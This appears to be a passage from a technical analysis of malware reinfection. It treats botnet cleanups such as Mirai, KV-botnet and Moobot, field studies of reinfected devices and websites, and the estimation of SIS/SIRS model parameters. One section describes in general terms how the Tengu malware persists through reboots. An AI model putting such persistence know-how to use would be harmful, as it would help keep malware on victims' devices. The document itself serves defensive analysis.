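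Antivirus software removes malware from storage, roughly as a reboot clears it from memory. If the software keeps running, it may also block the next copy, at least until the attackers alter the malware. But owners have to run it on the infected device. About a third of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not remove malware from a camera.

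### Taking a host offline or replacing it

Unplugging a camera's power cable clears Mirai, but the camera is susceptible again when it restarts. If someone unplugs only the network cable, Mirai keeps running and the camera is still infected when it reconnects.

A provider can produce the second outcome from a distance. The provider in the Mirai study put infected customers in a "walled garden", which limited their connection to 41 approved sites, such as online banking and pages with cleanup tools. Customers could leave by filling in a form about what they had done, and the provider released everyone after 30 days even if they never got in touch. Its staff couldn't see whether a device was clean. A customer who did nothing would have stopped spreading Mirai for up to 30 days and then started again. The SIRS model can't represent this, because a host that leaves R always goes to S rather than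 straight back to I.

Replacing the device is the most thorough option, and for some hosts it is the only lasting one, because manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for old models ("end of life"). After Mirai's large attacks in 2016, the manufacturer Hangzhou Xiongmai planned to recall 4.3 million camera products from the US market. Cao and colleagues expected owners to ignore such recalls, because an infected camera works normally.

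### How resets and restored copies undo protection

A factory reset erases the owner's changes along with the malware, so a changed password reverts to the default. In January 2024, a US operation targeted Moobot, malware that criminals had installed on Ubiquiti routers with default passwords and that Russian military intelligence then took over. The FBI deleted the malicious files and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The main risk afterward was a factory reset, which removes those rules. The Justice Department warned that an owner who resets the router without changing the password leaves it open to reinfection.

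The FBI nevertheless advised victims to begin with a factory reset, because it clears malicious files from storage, and then to install the latest firmware, change the default passwords and set up their own firewall rules. Completing all four steps moves an infected router from I to R, while stopping after the reset moves it only to S. If the FBI had already protected the router, a reset alone moves it from R to S.

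Servers have a similar problem with images (saved copies of a whole disk) and snapshots (saved states of a virtual machine). Suppose an administrator saves an image in January, patches a flaw in March, and restores the image in June after a disk fails. The flaw returns, even if the server never had malware. If the server was already infected in January, the malware returns too. The restored server moves to R only if the image was both clean and patched.

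The old image matters even if nobody restores the original server from it, because companies often start new servers from a stored image. Each server started from the January copy is susceptible from the start. In a model, these servers are births into S. Patching existing servers doesn't prevent these births, so the administrator has to patch the image as well.

### The KV-botnet routers

The clearest case of temporary protection is the US cleanup of the KV-botnet, a network of infected devices under an attacker's control. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, used it to hide where its attacks came from. Most of the devices were Cisco and NetGear routers that their manufacturers no longer supported.

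The KV malware lived in memory, so restarting a router removed it. But in the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which a judge approved on December 6, 2023, an agent explained that some routers run for long periods without a restart, and that owners who don't know about the infection have no reason to restart them. Even after a restart, the router would still be vulnerable.

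The FBI used the botnet's command system to find infected routers in the United States and delete the malware. It also blocked the channels the botnet could use to contact and reinfect a router, and made any remaining malware communicate only with itself. The FBI asked the court for permission to repeat these steps for 14 days. It chose measures that owners could reverse, which were less intrusive than seizing the routers.

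Restarting a router undoes the blocking, according to another FBI affidavit in the case. The Justice Department's January 2024 announcement, *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, also described the protective steps as "temporary in nature" and said that a router restarted without similar measures would be vulnerable to reinfection. The department urged owners to replace end-of-life routers.

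A restart therefore helps an infected router by moving it from I to S, but sets back a protected one by moving it from R to S. If routers restart at a constant rate, that rate is ω. With one restart every 100 days on average, 74% of the cleaned routers would still be protected after 30 days, 37% after 100 days and 3% after a year.

The same double effect has an odd consequence for malware that spreads by itself. Suppose defenders clean and protect infected hosts at rate c, while all hosts restart at rate ρ. Both events end infections, so γ is ρ + c. Only the defenders' cleanups protect, so q is c/(ρ + c), and since restarts end the protection, ω is ρ. The formula for the endemic level becomes

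i* = (1 − (ρ + c)/β) / (1 + c/ρ)

With β = 0.3 and c = 0.09 per day, the endemic level is 7% with one restart every 100 days and 19% with one every ten days. Restarting more often shortens infections, but here the loss of protection outweighs that benefit. Infections become too short for the malware to persist only above 0.21 restarts per day, or about one every five days.

Other court-authorized operations have used protections, some more durable than others. One operation targeted Cyclops Blink, malware on firewall devices and routers that the Justice Department attributed to Russian military intelligence.

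| Operation | Protection | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclops Blink, March 2022 | Closed remote management ports | Restart |
| KV-botnet, December 2023 | Blocked contact with the botnet | Restart |
| Moobot, January 2024 | Firewall rules against remote management | Factory reset or a change in the router's settings |
| TP-Link routers, announced April 2026 | Corrected settings and blocked the original way in | Factory reset or a change in the router's settings |

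A router restarts after every power cut, but a factory reset is normally deliberate. Protection that lasts until a factory reset should therefore have a much lower ω than protection that ends with a restart, although none of the announcements says how often owners restart or reset their routers.

The Cyclops Blink operation also left thousands of devices infected. The FBI removed the malware only from the devices that relayed the attackers' commands. The other devices could no longer receive commands through those relays, but they stayed in I until their owners acted. Three weeks after the authorities published removal instructions in February 2022, most of the originally infected devices still had the malware.

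### What came back after the cleanup

Volt Typhoon tried to get its routers back almost at once. *KV-botnet*, a report by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at the network company Lumen, describes a burst of activity from December 8 to 11, 2023, just after the FBI's first warrant. The attackers' server connected to 3,045 devices, including 2,158 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all such firewalls on the internet.

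Black Lotus Labs found that 630 of the 3,045 had contact with the server on more than one day in December and called this a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%. This rate does not measure the share of cleaned routers that were infected again, because a second contact could be a second attempt after a failed first one. Also, most of the 3,045 cannot have been routers that the FBI had cleaned, because the whole operation covered hundreds of devices and the botnet had been gaining only about 100 a month.

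Lumen also stopped carrying traffic to the attackers' servers, in December and again in January. Its researchers saw no new control servers for this part of the botnet during January 2024 and concluded that this part was no longer effectively active. Many of the cleaned routers have presumably restarted since then and lost their protection. If few of them caught the KV malware again, it is probably because hardly anyone was still spreading it. Someone fitting a model to the infection counts alone could easily mistake the lack of reinfections for immunity.

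Another part of the botnet did recover. The JDY cluster, which scanned the internet for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024. In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs reported that it had grown to more than 1,500 again. This growth is only weak evidence that cleaned hosts were reinfected, as SIS would predict. The researchers believed that the FBI had concentrated on the KV cluster, so many of the lost JDY devices may never have been cleaned. JDY also used to consist entirely of two Cisco router models, but it now includes devices from Ubiquiti, Hikvision, Linksys and several other manufacturers, so much of the growth must have come from types of device it had not infected before.

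SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet* is the one report of a particular device returning. It covered findings from November 2024 by the security company SecurityScorecard, which had seen the botnet re-emerge that September. The active devices included one in New Caledonia that had previously been inactive. It could have been reinfected, or its earlier cleanup could have failed. SecurityScorecard also listed NetGear ProSAFE devices in the revived network, which doesn't quite fit Lumen's view that only JDY survived.

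SecurityScorecard's better-known figure comes from *Volt Typhoon Compromises 30% of Cisco RV320/325 Devices in 37 Days* (2024), which estimated how many of the observed routers might have been compromised over that period. The report didn't follow cleaned routers, so the figure has no bearing on reinfection.

### Malware that survives the cleanup

The discussion of reboots so far assumes that the malware is only in memory. Nozomi Networks' July 2026 analysis, *Tengu*, describes a relative of Mirai that also gets in by guessing passwords but is designed to remain on the device. Tengu adds itself to the programs that the device launches at startup. A second process checks every minute whether the main one is still running and restarts it if it isn't.

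Tengu also keeps the device's restart timer running, whereas Mirai switches it off because a restart would remove Mirai. Tengu resets the timer only while its main process is alive, so if somebody kills that process, the device soon restarts by itself and Tengu gets a chance to launch again from the startup list. Tengu also damages the programs an administrator would normally use to restart or shut down the device.

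A device with Tengu goes quiet during the restart and is active again soon afterward, which can look just like reinfection from outside. The router in the laboratory test showed the same pattern, but it was clean in between and caught Mirai again in less than two minutes on average. A change in the malware's version doesn't prove reinfection, since Tengu can download updates.

The two cases call for different responses. Suppose the owners of 100 devices infected with Tengu change the passwords and then reboot, but Tengu survives and is soon active again on all 100. There have been no removals, and the new passwords may be keeping out every new attack. The owners need a way to remove the old infection. An analyst who mistook the surviving infections for reinfections would record 100 removals, set q to zero and conclude that new passwords give no protection.

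The simplest way to tell surviving malware from a new infection is to restart the device with its network cable unplugged and inspect it before reconnecting. Malware running then can't have come from a new attack. Nozomi Networks recommends checking the startup entries before returning a device to service. Finding nothing is less conclusive, because a dormant file may remain, as it did on one of the laboratory devices.

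A reboot removes only part of some malware. VPNFilter, which infected routers and storage devices in 2018, had a first stage that survived a reboot and a second stage that did not. The Justice Department still asked owners to reboot their devices. The first stage would then request new instructions, which helped the authorities find infected devices. The department warned that devices were still vulnerable to "reinfection with the second stage malware", but the definition used here would count this as a failed removal because the first stage was still on the device.

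Owners of QNAP storage devices infected with the QSnatch malware had to both remove it and prevent reinfection. According to an official alert quoted by Security Affairs, about 62,000 devices worldwide were infected in mid-June 2020. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its British counterpart told owners to run a full factory reset and then update the firmware. They gave the same advice for devices that no longer had the malware, because removing it had not prevented reinfection.

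## How often cleaned hosts were infected again

Of 97 home internet customers whose devices had caught Mirai, only five had another recorded infection over about five months of follow-up, even though a reboot leaves a device open to the attack that infected it. Attackers compromised websites again more often, hitting 19% of phishing sites within 24 weeks and 22% of one group of hijacked sites within 30 days of cleanup. All these figures depend on how long a host had to stay quiet before the researchers counted its next infection as new.

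### Home devices with Mirai

Çetin and colleagues ran a randomized trial of cleanup warnings and a longer follow-up at the same European internet provider. They learned of infections from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that sends providers daily lists of infected addresses. To see whether an infection continued, they also used decoy devices and a "darknet", a set of about 300,000 unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic is recorded. Mirai scans addresses at random, and roughly one in 14,000 belonged to this darknet, so an infected device that scans heavily soon hits it. Mirai's probes also carry a number that identifies them. The darknet recorded about 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's network, around ten times as many as either of the other sources.

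In the trial, which ran from November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly divided 123 newly infected customers into three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them in its walled garden, emailed another 40, and gave 43 no warning for 14 days. The researchers also tracked 97 customers the provider had quarantined between June and October 2017 using an older version of the warning. Two more groups came from the provider's budget brand and its business service, neither of which warned customers about these infections.

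| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved warning | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning (control group) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older warning | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine with the improved warning ended infections faster than no warning, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Email made no measurable difference. The small difference between the two versions of the quarantine warning could also be due to chance.

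Most infections ended even when nobody warned the customer. About 37% of the infections in the control group appeared in the darknet only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Infections at businesses lasted longer, perhaps because businesses leave their cameras and routers running. The table is therefore mainly evidence about the removal rate, γ. It doesn't measure the immunizing share, q, because a device that had only restarted also counted as clean.

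### The customers who reappeared within 35 days

The 35-day rule described earlier has a large effect on these results. Because of it, 34 customers who reappeared between day 15 and day 35 count as still infected on day 14.

The percentages in the table imply that about 35 of the 220 customers in the trial and the older quarantine group were not clean after 14 days, so those 34 make up almost all the failures. Some of the 34 may have lost Mirai and caught it again, but the records can't show how many.

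The uncertainty is large compared with the reinfection figure that Çetin and colleagues reported. If all 34 customers had lost Mirai and caught it again, 15% would have been reinfected within five weeks, about three times the share in the five-month follow-up. If none had, the early reinfection rate could be close to zero, although the rule also misses any reinfection that began and ended within the first 14 days. At least some of the 34 were probably reinfected, since laboratory devices have caught Mirai again within an hour.

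In an estimate of q, any customer who caught Mirai again in that time should count as one removal without protection, followed by a new infection.

### Five months of follow-up

Çetin and colleagues measured reinfection separately among the 97 customers who had received the older quarantine warning. They watched the same three sources for five months and counted any reappearance as a reinfection. Five customers (5%) reappeared. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 12%.

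The paper's abstract reports that 5% of the customers "who remediated" were reinfected, but that is a percentage of all 97 customers, including the 12 or so who were not clean after 14 days. If all five reinfections were among the other 85, the share would be 6%.

The starting date matters more. The results section starts the five months after each customer's 35-day tracking period, but the methods section starts the count in November 2017 for everyone. If the count started in November, a customer warned in June could have caught Mirai in September and lost it again without being counted. The 5% would then leave out several months when some of these customers were at risk.

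The follow-up also had no comparison group, since the provider had quarantined all 97 customers. It shows that reinfection was rare after quarantine, but not whether quarantine made reinfection less likely.

### Why so few customers caught Mirai again

Çetin and colleagues expected many more reinfections than they found, because Mirai had quickly infected the devices in their laboratory. They looked for errors in the tracking and for changes in the customers' homes.

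An infected customer can seem to disappear when their internet address changes, but the provider's records linked addresses to customers, which ruled this out. Cleaned devices might also have caught other malware, or a new version of Mirai that lacked the recognizable number in its probes. The researchers could not rule this out in theory, but they thought this unlikely because the overall level of Mirai in the darknet stayed roughly constant, and the customers who had disappeared from the darknet data did not turn up in the other two sources either.

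A simpler explanation is that the customers' own actions kept Mirai out. About 40% of the quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Some may have left the device unplugged, or reconnected it in a way that no longer exposed it to the internet. Others may have reset their router.

But most members of the control group, who had received no warning, also disappeared from the records and did not reappear. Çetin and colleagues concluded that the same cause might explain most of the low reinfection rate among quarantined customers, so deliberate cleanup may have played a smaller role. They could not identify the cause and left the question to future work.

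The control group provides limited evidence about reinfection. Its customers counted as clean only if they had no sightings for 21 days, so none of the clean customers could show an early reinfection. Customers whom Shadowserver still reported after the first 14 days also went into quarantine, so some of the group received help during the remaining three weeks. The group does show that 74% of customers without an initial warning dropped out of the records within two weeks and stayed out for at least three more.

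Brief exposure could account for part of this. The researchers gave the example of someone who takes a storage device to a friend's house, where Mirai infects it, and then brings it home. The home router might then shield it from further attacks. Many infections lasted less than an hour, which fits this explanation but also fits a quick restart.

A low reinfection count is therefore compatible with very different values of q. The cleaned devices may have had new passwords, or they may have still been vulnerable but unplugged or unreachable. Five months of records from outside the home can't show which explanation is right.

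### Later studies of warned users

A second trial with a Dutch provider examined more closely what customers did. In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 177 customers with Mirai-type infections to quarantine, email or no immediate warning. The warning listed five steps: identify the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change the router's password.

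In a phone survey, 92% of the warned customers said they had taken at least one of the five steps, but only 24% had taken all five. Taking all five raised the probability of cleanup by 32%, while competing malware in the home network lowered it by 54%. Many customers chose their own combination of steps, so two households that both count as clean can have very different chances of reinfection.

In Japan, a free web service lets people check whether their home devices are infected. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) covers the service's first 27 months, from February 2022 to May 2024. The service compares a visitor's internet address with the past 24 hours of darknet and decoy records. Of 114,747 users, 171 had an infection. The service advised those 171 users to update the firmware, reboot and check again.

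A second check is valid only after at least 24 hours, because an earlier one can pick up traffic from before the cleanup. Only 67 of the 171 users came back after that long, and 59 of them (88%) had clean devices. The status of the other 104 is unknown, so the cleanup rate was between 35%, if all of them stayed infected, and 95%, if all of them cleaned their devices.

The remaining eight of the 67 were either still infected or infected again. A single recheck can't distinguish between the two or detect a reinfection a week later. Sasaki and colleagues provide a recent estimate of cleanup among people who chose to check twice, but not a reinfection rate.

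Their survey illustrates how clean devices can differ. Of the 11 respondents whose malware had gone, nine said they had taken some action. Six had followed the advice on firmware and rebooting, two had got a replacement device, and one had changed the name of the Wi-Fi network. Changing the name does nothing against malware, but the researchers assumed that the device had rebooted in the process. It was clean at the second check but probably just as vulnerable as before.

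### PCs

The evidence for PCs is mostly repeated warnings. In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) studied 1,736 quarantines, mainly for PC malware, of 1,208 home internet customers between April and October 2017. That means 528 of the quarantines were repeats. Most customers were quarantined only once, and the researchers describe reinfection rates as "quite low".

Failed removals could easily account for many of the 528 repeats, so the figure is not a count of reinfections. About two-thirds of customers used an option to release themselves from quarantine, and 71% of these had removed the infection during their first stay. The other 29% went back online still infected, so the provider could quarantine them again without any new attack. Of the customers who came back for a second stay, 48% were clean afterward.

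One provider contacted the same customer 36 times about Conficker, a worm that infects Windows PCs. The number of warnings doesn't show whether the customer repeatedly cleaned a PC that was then reinfected from another machine or a USB stick, or whether the PC had the worm the whole time.

### Websites that hosted phishing pages

Criminals who imitate banks often put their fake login pages on web servers they have broken into. After a site's owner deletes the fake page, the flaw that let the attacker in may still be there.

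In *What we now know about phishing websites*, Clayton (2009) presented joint research with Tyler Moore and Henry Stern that included measurements of how often websites used for phishing were broken into again. They counted a site as recompromised if new phishing pages appeared on it more than a week after the earlier ones. The gap was meant to exclude cases where one attacker put up several pages during the same break-in.

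Many of the sites left their visitor statistics open to the public, including the search terms that had brought people there. The researchers identified searches that attackers had probably made. Some were for software versions with known flaws, some for existing phishing pages, and some for "shells", control programs that earlier attackers had left on the server.

| Phishing sites | Recompromised within 4 weeks | Within 24 weeks |
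|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 19% |
| With public visitor statistics | 15% | 33% |
| Public statistics, attackers' searches found | 19% | 48% |
| Public statistics, no such searches found | 14% | 29% |

Almost half of the recompromises in the first row happened in the first four weeks. This pattern would arise if some owners had fixed the flaw and others had not, because attackers tend to recompromise the most easily found unrepaired sites first.

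The higher rates in the third row suggest that attackers find vulnerable sites through search engines, and that if one attacker can find a site this way, others can too. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching*, the researchers' summary of their work, describes 25 cases in which they had daily statistics from before the second break-in. The suspicious search came on the day of the break-in in 20 cases, earlier in four and later in one. This timing supports the idea that the searches led to the attacks.

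The researchers pointed out that sites with public statistics may also be less secure in general. Even those without any suspicious searches had a 24-week reinfection rate of 29%, compared with 19% for all sites. An owner who leaves the statistics open may neglect other settings too.

The one-week rule can both overcount and undercount reinfections. In 83% of the recompromises, the new pages were in a different directory, which the researchers took as strong evidence of a different attacker. Some of the remaining 17% may have been the original attacker returning through access that the owner had never removed. The rule also excludes any new attacker who arrived within a week, even if the owner had cleaned the site thoroughly.

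Leftover shells make the classification harder. Suppose an owner deletes a fake bank page but misses the first attacker's shell, and a second attacker finds the shell through a search engine and uses it to install another page. The attack is new, but the earlier infection was never fully removed. By the definitions used here, this is a failed removal that helped the second attacker, although Clayton would count it as a recompromise if a week had passed. Of the 204 sites with suspicious searches, 47 had searches for shells.

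The researchers also tested whether public lists of phishing sites help attackers choose targets. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, sites on one such list, PhishTank, had a slightly lower recompromise rate than others. In their view, publicity prompted owners to make repairs, and this outweighed any help it gave attackers.

### Websites that Google flagged

The largest of these studies, *Remedying Web Hijacking* by Li, Ho and colleagues, used Google's records of 760,935 incidents between July 2014 and June 2015 in which attackers took over legitimate websites. Google's Safe Browsing system flagged sites that tried to install malware on visitors' computers, and its Search Quality system flagged sites that attackers used for scams or to manipulate search results.

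A site counted as clean when Google no longer found symptoms of the attack. Owners could ask for a new check. Without a request, Safe Browsing waited at least 14 days before rescanning a site, while Search Quality rechecked it when Google's crawler next visited. By the end of the study, 59.5% of the sites had become clean.

When owners first asked Google to lift a warning, Google found that the site was still compromised in 14% of Safe Browsing cases and 22% of Search Quality cases. A study that relied on owners' reports would have counted these sites as clean and might later have recorded the same infection as a new one.

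After a site's first incident, Li and colleagues looked for another within 30 days. Because Google recorded incidents by the day, a site had to be clean for at least one day before a new incident could count. Attackers compromised just over 12% of the cleaned sites again, including 6.0% of Safe Browsing sites and 22.3% of Search Quality sites.

Differences in scanning frequency may explain some of that gap. If attackers retook a site two days after its owner cleaned it, Safe Browsing might not have scanned it in between and would then have recorded one long incident. Search Quality could scan more often, so it was more likely to detect the clean days. The two systems also detect different kinds of attack, so the 22.3% may partly reflect attackers who are more persistent or harder to remove.

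Many reinfections happened quickly. Among sites reinfected during the 30 days, more than 10% of the Safe Browsing sites and more than 20% of the Search Quality sites were reinfected within one day. Within 15 days, the figures were 77% and 85%.

The researchers attributed reinfection to owners who had removed the visible damage but not its cause, commonly by leaving a backdoor in place, keeping an old password or running outdated software. An old password or outdated software leaves a clean site susceptible. A backdoor lets the attacker keep access, so malicious pages can return without a new break-in. Google's scans looked for symptoms on the site's pages, so they could miss a backdoor that was not in use. An unknown part of the 12% must therefore be incomplete cleanups.

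The length of a site's first infection had almost no correlation with whether it was infected again (0.07). Sites that took weeks to clean were reinfected about as often as those cleaned in a day, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason for poor repairs.

Cleanup time also changed with repeated incidents. Among sites with more than one, 52.7% tended to take longer each time, by a median of 9.7 days per incident, while 36.1% became faster, by a median of 5.0 days. The standard SIS model assumes that γ is the same for a host's fifth infection as for its first, but it differed between infections for most of these sites, though the later attacks may have been harder to remove.

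In 2009, the website security company Dasient published a much higher reinfection rate, 39.6%. Dasient sold protection, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. The percentage alone doesn't show how long the company watched each site, what it accepted as clean, whether it counted a backdoor as a reinfection, or how typical its sample was. Without those details, the figure can't be used as an estimate of q.

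### Comparing the figures

| Hosts | What counted as clean | Earliest reinfection counted | Follow-up | Infected again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined customers with Mirai, 2017–18 | Absence from three sets of infection records | At least 35 days after the warning, by one of the paper's two descriptions | About 5 months | 5% |
| Japanese users with infected devices, 2022–24 | No sighting in the past 24 hours | No separation of old and new infections | One recheck | 12% still infected or infected again |
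| Phishing sites, reported in 2009 | No separate check | More than a week after the earlier pages | 4 and 24 weeks | 9% and 19% |
| Safe Browsing sites, 2014–15 | No symptoms on a rescan | One day after cleanup | 30 days | 6.0% |
| Search Quality sites, 2014–15 | No symptoms on a new visit or review | One day after cleanup | 30 days | 22.3% |

The studies required different numbers of quiet days before counting a new infection, so the last column doesn't show that home devices are four times safer after cleanup than scam sites. If Li and colleagues had required 35 quiet days, their 30-day rates would have been zero. Çetin and colleagues might have counted as many as 15% of their customers as reinfected within five weeks if they had required only one quiet day.

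The phishing sites' 9% after four weeks isn't directly comparable to the 12% for all of Google's sites after 30 days, because the gap rules differ here too. Many of Google's hijacked sites were hijacked again within days, so a one-week rule would have lowered the 12% considerably.

The number of attacks also varied between hosts. Mirai can reach an exposed device within minutes, whereas an attacker may have to search specifically for a vulnerable website. A host that stays clean for months may have good protection or may not have been attacked. None of the field studies recorded how many attacks each cleaned host resisted.

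The studies also counted different things. Çetin and colleagues tracked households rather than devices. Google generally grouped incidents by domain name and treated two attackers on the same site at the same time as one incident. The samples were also selective. The Japanese recheck covers people motivated enough to return, and Google's reinfection rates leave out the 40.5% of sites that never became clean during the study.

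The most useful figures are old. The Mirai follow-up ended in April 2018, Google's data end in June 2015, and the phishing researchers' visitor statistics end in March 2008. The Japanese data run to 2024 but include no follow-up after the recheck. Device malware has also changed since the Mirai trial. With persistent malware such as Tengu, a larger share of apparent reinfections would probably be failed removals.

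## Turning reinfection counts into a model rate

Published reinfection percentages cover periods from 30 days to 24 weeks, while the models require an immunizing share, q, and a return rate, ω. An analyst can convert the percentages into these parameters in five steps. By this method, cleanup protected roughly 82% to 95% of the 97 quarantined Mirai customers from reinfection for months. The value of q for a single removal could be much lower, because a device may have restarted and caught Mirai again several times before the removal that lasted.

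### Step 1: Convert the percentage to a hazard

The hazard is the number of reinfections per clean host per unit of time. If it stays constant at h, a share exp(−ht) of hosts is still clean after time t. A study that finds a share F reinfected by then implies

h = −ln(1 − F) / t

Five of 97 customers were reinfected in about 150 days, which gives a rate of 0.00035 per day, or about one reinfection per customer every eight years. In Google's Search Quality data, 22.3% of hijacked sites were reinfected within 30 days, which gives a rate of 0.0084 per day. The second rate is 24 times the first, although the percentages differ only by a factor of four.

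The formula works only if researchers watched every host for the whole period. Often they lose track of a clean host, or the study ends before the host is reinfected. Statisticians call such a record censored. Moore (2012), in *Survival analysis techniques for studying cybercrime*, lists 14 sample records of phishing sites. Attackers returned to three of the sites, after 8, 22 and 31 days. The records for the other 11 stop on March 31, 2008, between 52 and 140 days after the first compromise. Dividing the three recompromises by the 952 days of observation across all 14 sites gives a hazard of 0.0032 per day.

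If hosts drop out and the hazard may be changing, Moore recommends the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It multiplies the shares of hosts that stay clean in successive periods, counting only those still under observation. Suppose 10 of 100 hosts are reinfected in the first month, 40 others then drop out, and 5 of the remaining 50 are reinfected in the second month. The estimated share still clean is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the estimated share reinfected is 19%. Dividing 15 by 100 gives only 15%, because it treats the 40 missing hosts as clean in the second month, when they weren't observed.

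Time when a host can't catch the malware should not count either. Quarantine hardly affects the five-month Mirai figure, because the provider released everyone within 30 days, but it could take up most of the earlier 35-day tracking period.

This step goes wrong when hosts drop out for reasons related to their risk, for example because their owners unplugged them. A simple check is to repeat the calculation twice, first assuming that every missing host was reinfected and then that none was. Çetin and colleagues report that four customers in their two studies ended their contracts before the phone interviews. Even if all four belonged to the group of 97 and had been reinfected with Mirai, the share would rise only from 5% to 9%. For the Japanese recheck, the two results would be far apart, because most of its infected users never came back.

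### Step 2: Check whether the hazard is constant

SIS and SIRS models with constant rates give every susceptible host the same chance of infection at a given moment. If the force of infection is steady and cleaned hosts are all alike, their reinfection hazard should be steady too.

The phishing sites don't fit this. Recompromise of 9% within four weeks gives a hazard of 0.024 per week. At that rate, attackers would have recompromised 43% of the sites within 24 weeks, but they had recompromised only 19%. Among sites that were still clean after four weeks, the hazard over the next 20 weeks was

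−ln(0.81 / 0.91) / 20 = 0.006 per week

or about a quarter of the earlier rate. The same calculation works for the other groups of phishing sites and for Google's hijacked sites. For the phishing sites, "early" means the first four weeks and "later" the next 20. For Google's sites, they are the first and second halves of the 30 days.

| Hosts | Early hazard per week | Later hazard per week | Total if the early hazard had lasted | Actual total |
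|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phishing sites | 0.024 | 0.006 | 43% | 19% |
| With public visitor statistics | 0.041 | 0.012 | 62% | 33% |
| Public statistics, attackers' searches found | 0.053 | 0.022 | 72% | 48% |
| Public statistics, no such searches found | 0.038 | 0.010 | 60% | 29% |
| Google Safe Browsing sites | 0.022 | 0.007 | 9% | 6% |
| Google Search Quality sites | 0.098 | 0.020 | 34% | 22% |

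The hazard falls in every row. For phishing sites, it probably falls more steeply than the figures show, because the researchers ignored any new page that appeared within a week of the old ones. Counting only the three weeks in which a recompromise could be recorded raises the early hazard for all sites from 0.024 to 0.031.

A mixture of exposed and protected hosts would produce this pattern. Suppose a share p of the sites remained exposed after cleanup, each with a constant hazard h, and the rest were fully protected. The share recompromised by time t is then

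F(t) = p × (1 − exp(−ht))

Setting F to 9% at four weeks and 19% at 24 weeks gives p = 19% and h = 0.155 per week. Attackers would return to an exposed site after six and a half weeks on average. By week 24, they would have recompromised nearly all the exposed sites, so the sites still clean would be mostly protected ones, even though no individual site had become safer. About a fifth of the population would follow the SIS model and the rest the SIR model.

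Light Blue Touchpaper reasoned that, with so many vulnerable machines available, those attacked repeatedly must differ somehow from the others. Clayton (2009) concluded in *Searching for evil, and what we find* that owners were cleaning sites without fixing the underlying problem.

Two percentages can't confirm the mixture, though, because a formula with two unknowns can fit any two percentages that rise this slowly. The hazard might instead vary smoothly from site to site. If it followed a gamma distribution, a common choice for such variation, the same data would imply that 15% of sites are recompromised after 12 weeks and 27% after two years. The two-group mixture gives 16% and 19%. Six months of data can hardly distinguish the two models, but a longer study could.

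The hazard can also fall because conditions change over time. Attackers may lose interest, or owners may patch their sites some weeks after deleting the fake page. Comparing hosts cleaned in different months helps distinguish a loss of interest from a mixture. If attackers gave up in March, the hazard drops in March for every group, regardless of cleanup date, while in a mixture it drops a certain number of weeks after cleanup. Late patching also produces the mixture's pattern, so ruling it out requires checking the software on the sites.

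Failed removals also raise the early hazard, because surviving malware tends to reappear quickly. More than a fifth of the reinfections among Search Quality sites came within one day of cleanup. That is a hazard of over 0.04 per day, at least 16 times the rate in the second half of the month. Some of this spike probably came from backdoors that the owners had missed. If the hazard is roughly constant when the analyst recalculates it without the first few days, the apparent mixture may have come mostly from incomplete cleanup. But this also discards the fastest real reinfections, so inspecting a sample of the hosts is better.

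### Step 3: Separate protection from lack of attack

To tell whether a low hazard reflects protection or a lack of attacks, the analyst needs the force of infection on similar hosts that have never had the malware, and calculates

hazard among cleaned hosts / force of infection on never-infected hosts

The ratio here is the infection rate of cleaned hosts divided by that of other hosts. A shortage of attackers lowers both rates and leaves the ratio unchanged. A ratio of 1 suggests SIS, since cleaned hosts are as easy to infect as any others, while a ratio of 0 suggests SIR, since cleaned hosts are not reinfected. A ratio above 1 means the cleaned hosts are an especially vulnerable group.

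The choice of comparison hosts can change the answer completely. Çetin and colleagues worked with a provider that had several million customers. Shadowserver reported 658 of the provider's internet addresses as infected with Mirai in the 321 days from June 2017 to mid-April 2018. If the provider had three million customers, the average customer's hazard was about 0.0000007 per day. The 97 cleaned customers had a hazard of 0.00035 per day, about 500 times as high.

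But most of those millions presumably owned nothing that Mirai could infect. At the other extreme, the six laboratory devices that caught Mirai again took 21 minutes on average, a hazard of about 69 per day. Using that hazard for comparison gives a ratio of 0.000005. The same five reinfections therefore suggest either extreme vulnerability or almost perfect protection, depending on the comparison group.

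A fair comparison would use customers who had an exposed, vulnerable device but had never been infected. The ratio would be 1 if there were about 5,800 such customers and 0.1 if there were only 580, but nobody counted them. The detection methods would also have to match. The researchers looked for reinfections in three sets of records, but the 658 addresses come from only one, which makes the ratio too high.

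Hosts that have been infected before also tend to be the ones that were more vulnerable to begin with. Suppose a tenth of all hosts face an infection hazard of 0.10 per week and the rest face 0.01. The average for never-infected hosts is 0.019. More than half of first infections occur in the vulnerable tenth, so if cleanup changes nothing, the cleaned hosts have an average hazard of 0.057. This is three times the never-infected average, although no host became easier to infect. If cleanup fully protected half of the cleaned hosts of each type, the ratio would still be 1.5, and an analyst could miss the protection.

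The remedy is to compare hosts of the same type. *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014) describes a case-control study that compares compromised web servers with others to find what raises the risk of compromise. Such studies show which characteristics to match. For home devices, the device model is an obvious characteristic to match. In the Mirai study, about half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage units. This difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a group of cleaned hosts contains a larger share of routers than the infected group it came from.

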